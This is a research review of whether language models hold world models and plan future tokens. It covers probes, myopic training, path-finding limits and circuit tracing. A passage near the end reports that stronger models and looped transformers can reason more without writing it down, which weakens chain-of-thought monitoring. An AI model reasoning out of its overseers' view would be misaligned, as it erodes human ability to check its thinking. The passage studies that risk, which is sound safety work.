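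In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the coordinates were tokenized. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. A linear probe on these tokens recovered their positions with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances well.

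Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could see. They then probed for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little physics explains the difference. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

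To predict well from only two positions, a model must calculate the acceleration, which comes from the force. A model given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and extrapolate along it, which gave better long-range predictions.

The 2025 study is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. But a model without Newton's law can still represent the orbit, and Kepler's description is enough to predict orbits.

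### What counts as a world model

Researchers disagree partly about how much a world model has to get right. The 2024 taxi study counts a model as having recovered its world only if it accepts every legal sequence and no others. Othello-GPT would fail this test because of its rare illegal moves, and many people would fail it too. Li and colleagues look instead for a representation of the board that affects the model's moves. Beckmann and colleagues suggest replacing the question of whether a model has a world model with questions about which abilities it has, such as keeping track of its position or heading for a goal, and when each one fails.

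The stricter tests reveal failures that ordinary scores miss, including in large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about which of three people sits where. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They also tested whether it accepted the same further clues after two different sets of clues that meant the same thing, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1.

The interventions on Othello-GPT and the taxi model are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models track only which words follow which. When researchers changed the board or position that a model represented, its moves changed as the rules of Othello or the streets of Manhattan required. The evidence that Llama-2 uses its map is weaker, and the map is good for the world but poor for New York.

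GPT-3 had the same kind of training, so it very likely represents some of what its texts describe. It could use those representations to anticipate what comes next, but having them doesn't show that it does. A model can represent where the taxi is without representing any of the turns still to come.

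## Probing for text not yet written

Researchers can train the same kind of probe to predict something about text the model has not yet written, such as a word a few tokens ahead, the topic of the next paragraph or the length of the whole answer. Labels are easy to get because researchers only have to let the model keep writing.

### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single hidden state reveals about the next few tokens in GPT-J, a base model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". The model uses the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", but that state might also encode "York" and "City".

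They trained linear probes to predict the later tokens from that one state. They also used activation patching, copying the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", where it replaced the last token's state at the same layer. If GPT-J then wrote "New York City", the copied state must have carried some of that information. Because an ordinary prompt might not bring the information out, they also tried a learned prompt, which uses lists of numbers instead of words. They trained these numbers to make the later tokens as likely as possible and kept GPT-J's own parameters fixed.

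The table shows how often each method found the token that GPT-J went on to write. The first column of results is for layer 14 and the second is for each method's best layer.

| Method | One token after the next | Three tokens after the next |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | about 25% | 15–16% |
| Copied state, ordinary prompt | about 20% | 36.5% |
| Copied state, learned prompt | about 49% | 46.9% |

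For one token after the next, simple counts of token pairs were right 20% of the time.

The linear probes got worse with distance, but the copied state with an ordinary prompt did better, probably because Pal and colleagues also gave GPT-J the correct tokens in between. When it had to produce "City", its input already included "New York". The results for copied states therefore mix what the state encodes with what GPT-J can predict from the latest words. The linear probes used only the hidden state, so their scores are a cleaner measure of what it encodes, although they can miss information encoded in a more complicated way.

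The test also favoured predictable text, because it used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Even there, the learned prompt's accuracy depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence. When predicting the token after the next one, it was right 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. Names that span several tokens were no easier to predict than other text.

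The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. The last layer only has to produce scores for the next token, so information about later tokens can disappear by then.

### The next paragraph

Most topics last longer than four tokens. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read the whole next paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small post-trained model.

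They copied the states from all layers at the break into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. Unlike Pal's team, they gave it none of the real text. They also trained a linear probe to predict a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the next paragraph, and a separate program turned this summary back into text. For comparison, they had the model continue from the first few tokens of the real paragraph without the text before it. The table shows how similar each result was to the real paragraph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and how often it was at least in a related field.

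| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | Related field or closer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| Copied states | 0.43 | 43% |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 | – |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 76% |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% |

The states at the break were therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. They revealed the topic much better than the details. Only 3% of the paragraphs generated by the probe and 15% of those generated from copied states shared details and some supporting facts with the real paragraph, compared with 79% of those the model regenerated from the full earlier text.

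The probe was trained on about a million of the model's texts, so it may have learned which topics tend to follow each other and filled in some of the answer itself. Copying the states avoids this problem because it involves no training. It still produced a related topic far more often than an empty prompt did, so the states at the break contain information about what comes next.

Pochinkov and colleagues also checked when this information appears, using Gemma 2 9B and pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They copied states from the ten tokens on either side of the break. Text generated from states before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Gemma seems to take up the next topic when it reaches the break. However, the method reads one position at a time,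 and a state from the middle of a sentence will lead the model to finish that sentence. The next topic could also have been represented at earlier positions and retrieved by attention at the break.

A similar probe predicted an outline of the whole answer from Llama's hidden states at the end of the prompt. It often got the general subject right but few of the details.

### The whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that a prompt's hidden states do reveal several properties of the whole answer. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, in base and post-trained versions. Their probes were small neural networks that predicted:

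- how many tokens the answer would have
- how many steps a maths solution would take
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether that choice would be correct
- whether the model would correctly judge a statement after discussing it

The probes did better than chance on all six. They also worked on other collections of questions, though less well. Length and number of steps were much easier to predict for the post-trained models than for the base models.

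Some of these properties are easy to guess from the question alone. A teacher can tell that one maths problem will take more steps than another, whoever solves it. If the hidden states encode how hard a problem is, a probe can learn that hard problems get long answers, even if the model hasn't settled on a length. Predicting which option the model will choose after an explanation is more interesting, because the model may have an answer before it writes its reasons. But it could also start with a mild preference and work out its answer as it goes.

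Dong and colleagues added examples in which the model had already written part of its answer, cut off a few tokens before the animal or the chosen option. Clues in those partial answers may also explain some of the probes' success.

They also probed for two of the properties, the animal and whether the choice was correct, throughout the answer. The probes were accurate at the start, got worse in the middle and improved again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model starting with an overall plan, then writing word by word, then forming a clearer plan. But the probes may also do well at the start because the prompt has only just ended, and at the end because the text so far nearly reveals the properties being probed. The results don't show whether the states the probes read influence what the model writes.

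### Why chat models are easier to read

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that post-training makes later tokens easier to predict. They trained linear probes on the base version of Llama 2 7B and on a version trained on human preferences. The probes predicted the three tokens after the next one in each model's own text, and did better on the preference-trained model.

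Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the text itself. When preference-trained models continue their own writing, they give their top choice a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. A model that always gave its top choice a probability of 0.9 would produce its most likely three-token continuation 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that always gave it 0.7. A probe could therefore predict upcoming tokens much more easily from the first model, even if neither model represented anything beyond the next token.

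The preference-trained models also repeated themselves across answers. When Li's team collected 100 continuations of the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of them on average. Shared phrases often came in the same order, like the headings of an outline. The team calls this an implicit blueprint and argues that it helps the models write long, coherent texts. The overlap could come from a plan, but a model that has learned a narrow range of good answers would also produce it by choosing one likely token after another.

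They also ran each model on the other's text. The base model's hidden states predicted the preference-trained model's text better than the preference-trained model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. So the preference-trained model's advantage comes at least partly from the text itself. Probe results from chat models therefore probably overstate how much of its own later text a base model such as GPT-3 encodes.

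### Why next-token training can encode the future

There is good theoretical reason to expect even a base model to hold some information about later text. Suppose a program writes digits in a repeating cycle of three: 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 with equal probability. A reader who joins partway through doesn't know which place in the cycle comes next. The probabilities the reader assigns to the three places are called a belief state.

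Each new digit changes the belief state by Bayes' rule:

new belief in place j ∝ Σ old belief in place i × p(digit, then place j | place i)

Suppose the reader gives each of the three places a probability of 1/3 and then sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or a random digit that came up 1, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So the next digit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the reader then sees a 0, it was either the random digit, with weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or the fixed 0, also with weight 1/3. The fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are therefore equally likely to come next.

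If the reader had seen 0 and then 1, only one explanation would fit, because a 1 can't come directly after the random digit. The next digit would have to be the random one.

| Digits seen | What comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any of the three places | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | the random digit | 50% | 100% |

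The next digit is a coin toss in all three cases, but the probabilities for the digit after it differ between them. A network that kept only its next-digit probabilities could not tell the cases apart. The belief state preserves the difference and gives the network what it needs for every later prediction.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers only to predict the next token in text from programs like this one. They calculated the correct belief state for each input and used linear probes to look for it in the hidden states.

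One program had three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the probe recovered the same fractal from the transformer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the probe alone. For this program, though, the next-token probabilities have much the same structure as the belief states, so the result is little evidence about whether the transformer anticipates text beyond the next token.

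Another program wrote two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. It has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The transformer was keeping distinctions that made no difference to the next token. The probe needed the hidden states from all layers together to find these distinctions. The last layer had lost much of this information, which fits the results for GPT-J.

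Transformers don't have to store belief states in this way, because a later position could look back at the earlier text and work out the belief state again. Somebody has also built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without a belief state that a linear probe can read. It is therefore a real finding that training produced belief states that a probe can read. But Shai and colleagues didn't change the belief states to see whether the predictions changed, so they haven't shown how the transformers use them.

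English is also a big step from three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes this objection and sets out a more realistic test. A language model writes ordinary text while the researchers steer it towards one of eight unrelated features at a time, switching between them according to a random process they choose. They can then look for the belief state about that process in a model that is given the text.

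The running guess about who the murderer is in a detective novel would be a belief state of this kind, but it would forecast the author's story. In the digit example, a transformer that predicts a 0 after the random digit hasn't decided to write that 0, and doesn't choose the random digit to lead up to it.

### Do people do the same?

Telling prediction from correlation is also difficult in experiments on people. In *Shared Computational Principles for Language Processing in Humans and Deep Language Models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues analyzed recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a podcast. Given a word, a linear model could predict some of the brain activity from before the word began, which suggests that the listeners were anticipating it. Activity after the word also reflected how improbable GPT-2 had rated it.

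In *Evidence of a Predictive Coding Hierarchy in the Human Brain Listening to Speech* (2023), Charlotte Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and Jean-Rémi King compared GPT-2's hidden states with brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. The hidden states for the words heard so far predicted some of the brain activity. The match improved when the researchers added hidden states for words still to come, most of all for words about eight ahead. The added states came from the story's actual later words, not from GPT-2's guesses, so the improvement is evidence about the listeners, not about how far ahead GPT-2 predicts.

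Neighbouring words are related, though, so somebody who has just heard "peanut butter and" will have brain activity that is statistically linked to "jelly", whether or not they expect the word. Researchers can try to correct for such links, but removing them all is hard.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth raise a broader objection in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* They argue that language models match the brain because both represent useful general features of language, such as what kind of thing a word refers to. Predicting words is one way to learn such features, but the brain may represent them for other reasons. In support, they found that the hidden states best at predicting the next word were not the ones that best matched the brain. The brain studies are compatible with people and GPT-2 anticipating in similar ways, but shared features could explain much of the match.

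### Readable is not the same as planned

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at 4 could learn to predict the number ten places later, which is always 24. The state only has to encode that the current number is 4, because the probe can learn to map 4 to 24. The model can write the sequence by adding 2 each time, without representing 24 until it gets there.

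Probes on ordinary text can succeed in the same way. A hidden state that encodes only the subject of an essay lets a probe predict many of its later words. One useful control is to train a similar probe on the text alone, or on another model's hidden states for the same text. If the control probe predicts just as well, the original result doesn't show that the first model's hidden states contain anything special about what that model will write. Even if the original probe predicts better, the model could just have a preference that affects each word as it comes, so evidence of a plan still has to come from interventions.

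Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that two kinds of probe did not clearly show how far ahead small language models plan. They had trained the models themselves, using GPT-3's design. One kind of probe, used to predict later tokens in strings from an artificial grammar, clearly beat chance only for the very next token. The other, used to predict the model's later hidden states, had similar errors at every distance.

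They argue that a probe's score depends too much on how variable its target is. If the target is always 0, a probe gets it right every time, even though the hidden state has nothing to do with it. They therefore used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 if B never changes. Suppose A is a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and B equals A half the time and is otherwise 0. A probe that predicts B from A would often be wrong, but their mutual information is 1.66 bits.

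Hidden states contain too many numbers for every combination to be counted, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a network to sort them into groups. It sorted the states from before the model's answer into 256 groups and the final-layer state for each later token into 64. They then counted how often each pair of groups occurred together. Grouping loses most of the detail, so the results are useful only for comparing one distance with another.

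In the artificial grammar, the information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens later. The results were different when models had to find a route through a network of numbered points. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model wrote a route from point 1 to point 2, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. On these short routes, the states before the answer held more information about the second intermediate point (8) than about the first (11). They also held about 7.6 times as much information about a correct route that the model didn't write as about a dead end. On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45.

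These results suggest that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. Using mutual information also rules out a sequence that is always 0, 2, 4, 6 as evidence, since a later number that never changes carries no information. But the objection remains. If half the sequences were even numbers and half were odd, the current number would share one bit of information with any later one, and the model could still be only adding 2 each time.

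The result for short routes has a similar explanation. In these puzzles, only two points connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start, so the point before the goal is easier to narrow down than the first step. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. To test this, researchers could change what the hidden states encode about the point before the goal and see whether the model chooses a different first step.

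## Training experiments on whether models prepare for later words

Probes find information about later text in hidden states, but they don't show why it is there. Next-token training may have rewarded the model for computing information for later words, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token. To find out which, researchers have changed what training rewards and compared the resulting models.

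### How a later token trains an earlier position

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text. To see where its training signal comes from, suppose that each position had its own copy of them. Let g(i, j) be the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the copy at position i. The gradient for the shared parameters is then a double sum:

total gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ g(i, j)

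Because of the attention mask, g(i, j) is zero when j is less than i. With three predictions, the terms are:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | g(1, 1) | **g(1, 2)** | **g(1, 3)** |
| Computation at 2 | 0 | g(2, 2) | **g(2, 3)** |
| Computation at 3 | 0 | 0 | g(3, 3) |

The diagonal terms reward each position for predicting its own next token. The bold terms, where i is less than j, reward it for producing hidden states that later positions can use. A text of 2,048 tokens, GPT-3's maximum, has about two thousand diagonal terms and two million bold ones.

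The bold terms don't necessarily have more influence, though. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured both parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million parameters, and found that the diagonal part was larger throughout training.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a hidden state can come to help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones, such as working out a rhyme at the start of a line, where it makes no difference to the next word. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model may identify a text's topic as baseball in order to predict the next word, and the topic will also help it predict the words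 after that.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" used myopic training to separate pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one position because it will help at later ones, from breadcrumbs, in which information computed to predict the next word also happens to help later. Myopic training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones and learn to use what they find. If breadcrumbs are enough, the myopic model should predict about as well as an ordinary one. The difference in loss between the two models, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

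They first tried a task designed to need pre-caching. At each position n, a small two-layer transformer received a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch was off, the right answer was xₙ itself. If it was on, which happened with probability p, the right answer was

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easy way to do this is to compute sin(10xₙ) at position n, even though it is useless there, and then add up the relevant values at later positions. A model that doesn't prepare has to compute ten sines at once in its last layer. The table shows the loss divided by p, since the hard cases are rarer when p is small. A model that always output zero would score 1.26.

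| p | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than always answering zero. Linear probes on the ordinary models recovered sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer. The probes could not have derived it from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine, yet the model still learned to compute it.

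So next-token training can teach a transformer to prepare for later positions. But this isn't yet planning, because the model computes information it will need for a later answer but doesn't represent the answer itself. A large myopia gap doesn't show that a model has already selected a later word.

Multiplication, a more familiar task, gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's smallest design (124 million parameters) to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. The ordinary and myopic models were both perfectly accurate when one of the numbers had at most two digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

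The researchers also padded the numbers with extra zeros. This helped the ordinary model, which could apparently use the extra positions for part of the calculation. Training did not push the myopic model to do this, because predicting a filler zero takes no calculation. Its accuracy on five-digit multiplications fell from 39% to 5% when the numbers were padded to ten digits, perhaps because the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

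### Ordinary text

Models may not need to prepare this much to predict human writing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million web passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12, so the ordinary model gave the right token about 13% more probability on average. Using earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction from breadcrumbs alone. The myopic model predicted slightly better at the beginning of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and then fell behind.

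They also measured how much preparing for later words worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. They trained another model to predict only the next token while reading the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Wu and colleagues also gave Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters further training, both ordinary and myopic, and the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters up. These models had already had ordinary training, however, so the myopic versions started with whatever pre-caching they had learned. The results may partly reflect how well each model adapts when training stops rewarding pre-caching. GPT-3 is about 60 times the size of the largest Pythia model tested and can take in 32 times as much text at once as these experiments used, so it probably does more pre-caching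 than GPT-2. Hanna and Ameisen likewise report that planning increases with size in Qwen-3 models.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. The two gaps aren't comparable, though, because the 2026 version of myopic training is stricter. In the 2024 version, the matrices that turn an earlier hidden state into a key and a value still learn from the later loss. The 2026 version cuts off that signal too, so a myopic model may have trouble using even breadcrumbs.

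Probes for parts of speech did about as well on the myopic story models as on the ordinary ones, so the models' representation of grammar hardly depended on pre-caching. But pre-caching did help the ordinary models learn to represent how far into a story a passage was.

Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way a seemingly useless feature can arise, which they call circuit sharing. Since every position uses the same parameters, a model that learns to compute something where it is useful will often compute it elsewhere too. In Othello-GPT, they found that the diagonal part of the gradient did not measurably help the model represent squares that don't affect the next legal moves. The model still learned to represent these squares, though less reliably, through pre-caching and circuit sharing. This helps explain why Othello models sometimes confuse two boards with the same legal moves.

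Their last experiment examined why probes can read later tokens from hidden states. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed one feature at a time at one position and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden states. The features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to this map than those that mainly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the probes' success comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

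That conclusion is reasonable for the average token, but models could still plan at a small share of tokens. If planning doubled the probability of the right word at one token in a thousand, such as the rhymes in a collection that includes some poetry, the average loss would fall by log 2 / 1,000, or about 0.0007. That is too small to notice in a gap of 0.12.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated predicting the next token from storing information for later ones. They added an extra position after every token where the model makes its prediction, leaving the hidden state at the token itself free to store information. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion, which gives another estimate of how much the two tasks interfere.

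Much of the improvement came from the additional computation, since a control model that had the same extra positions but still combined prediction and preparation also improved. The separated model beat the control by only about 0.02 at every size. The two jobs therefore seem to compete only slightly, and the competition didn't get noticeably worse as the models grew.

### A path-finding task that training fails to teach

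Next-token training can also fail to teach a model to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that on some tasks it doesn't teach the model the right next token. They distinguish this from the common objection that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 87%. They see that as a problem with carrying out a plan, which could arise even if the model had learned the right next token at each step.

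In their task, several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. For example, it might list

31→8, 5→12, 8→66, 40→7, 5→31, 12→40

with 5 as the start and 66 as the goal. The answer is 5, 31, 8, 66. The only hard choice is between 12 and 31. One way to make it is to work backwards: 66 comes after 8, and 8 comes after 31.

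During training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. It can predict 8 by looking up which number follows 31, and 66 by looking up which follows 8, without knowing the goal. Once the model has learned this shortcut, its loss on those tokens is close to zero, and so is the gradient from that loss to earlier positions. The bold terms in the double sum therefore can't train the model to prepare for a token that it already predicts perfectly without preparation.

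The model can then learn to work backwards only from its loss on the first choice, and partial progress does not lower that loss. A model that traces two of three steps correctly still has to guess the first choice. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations might work, and the loss would not show which of the others were close.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. The models fit the training puzzles perfectly, but on new ones they did no better than chance, which is 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as models using the shortcut would.

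Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task, because each step was then a simple lookup. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier answer tokens during training, so the models had to predict the whole path from the prompt. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier puzzles, where a model learned the later points on the path before the earlier ones. The original failure was therefore not due to a lack of capacity.

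Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. An author may introduce a conflict, then a backstory invented to resolve it later. A model could learn to write the resolution from the conflict and backstory already in the text, without ever learning to choose a backstory in advance. They haven't tested this. Stories also differ from the puzzles in that they contain partial clues. In the example of the butler and the missing key, even a vague guess about the culprit lowers the loss, so a model can improve gradually.

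### How many steps fit in one forward pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used the same kind of puzzle but asked only for the first step of the path. This removes the shortcut, since there are no later points to look up. They trained each model on puzzles of a single length, without showing it any intermediate steps. The table gives the longest path on which each model did detectably better than chance.

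| Model | How it learned the task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | further training | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o | further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

The smallest model's success shows that next-token training can teach a transformer to look ahead without help. But at four or more steps, it only guessed, even with more layers or attention heads. The shortcut therefore can't be the only obstacle. This fits the other half of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, that the first choice is hard to learn when there is no partial credit.

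Larger models were much better at handling more paths but only slightly better at handling longer ones. Some models trained on shorter paths could handle up to eight steps, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. Their mistakes suggest that they were working backwards from the goal. On longer paths, 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors were points on the correct path but too far along it, as if the model had stopped working backwards too soon.

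Training on a mixture of short and long searches makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained this way learned to look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a model that has mastered three steps is close to mastering four. When Xu's team taught models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

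Writing helps a transformer because each written token goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can continue from that result. Within a single pass, attention at each layer reads hidden states from the layer below, so a longer text allows more parallel calculations but not a longer chain of them.

GPT-3's training text was probably more like the mixture than like puzzles of a single length. Some of it requires only easy look-ahead, such as choosing between "a" and "an", while rhymes and plots are harder. GPT-3 could have learned to look further ahead in the same way, by starting with short distances, and preparing a rhyme may take only a few steps anyway. Next-token training can teach small models this kind of preparation, but it can also fail to. Experiments on small models can't establish how often human text makes the skill worth learning for a model of GPT-3's size.

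OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining improves their base model's next-token predictions. Some design changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once for each token. That would allow such a model a longer chain of steps in one pass, so its limit may be higher than the seven steps measured in GPT-5.4.

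## Tracing the intermediate steps of an answer

Path-finding puzzles can show how many steps a model can fit into one forward pass, but not which steps it takes when it completes an ordinary sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Unlike the original GPT-3, Haiku was post-trained.

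### A readable substitute

The individual units, or neurons, in a model's feed-forward networks typically respond to many unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. To get around this, the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward networks using features, which often respond to one recognisable concept each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the details. From the hidden state x at each layer, the transcoder computes the features' activations:

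a = JumpReLU(Wx)

W has one row per feature, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each active feature contributes to the transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and feature activity, the latter so that few features are active at once. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at an average token.

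For each prompt, the researchers compute an attribution graph, which records how strongly each active feature drives later ones. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. In a made-up example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 1.5 from "Texas", 1.0 from "say a capital", 0.3 from "Dallas" and 0.4 from error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. "Texas" would then supply 47% of the input, and 12.5% would remain unexplained. The researchers remove the least important parts of the graph and group features with related meanings by hand.

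The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from Haiku. The researchers therefore treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". This suggests that Haiku identifies the state as an intermediate step, rather than only recalling an answer memorised from a similar sentence.

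When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The graph also contains such a direct link, so Haiku seems to use both this shortcut and the two-step route.

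In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Their published code loads the base version, which is more comparable to GPT-3 than Haiku is. The swap lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30%.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) automated the grouping of features and tried swaps between all 50 US states in Gemma 2 2B. They also tested three other kinds of two-step question. The table shows how often a swap produced the intended new answer, compared with changing the same number of random features in the same layers.

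| Question | Swaps | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These results are for the best of several settings for each pair, and the random features had a similar advantage. Some settings changed only the features for the final answer. Strengthening "Sacramento" features can make a model say "Sacramento" even if it doesn't normally reach that answer through California, so the success rates overstate the evidence for an intermediate step.

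The original Dallas experiment is better evidence because it changed only the state. It shows that Haiku can work out something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This isn't planning, since Haiku isn't going to write "Texas", but the same study's poem experiments do test for planning.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features in all three languages. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. A model that had only learned which tokens follow which would have to learn the answer separately in each language.

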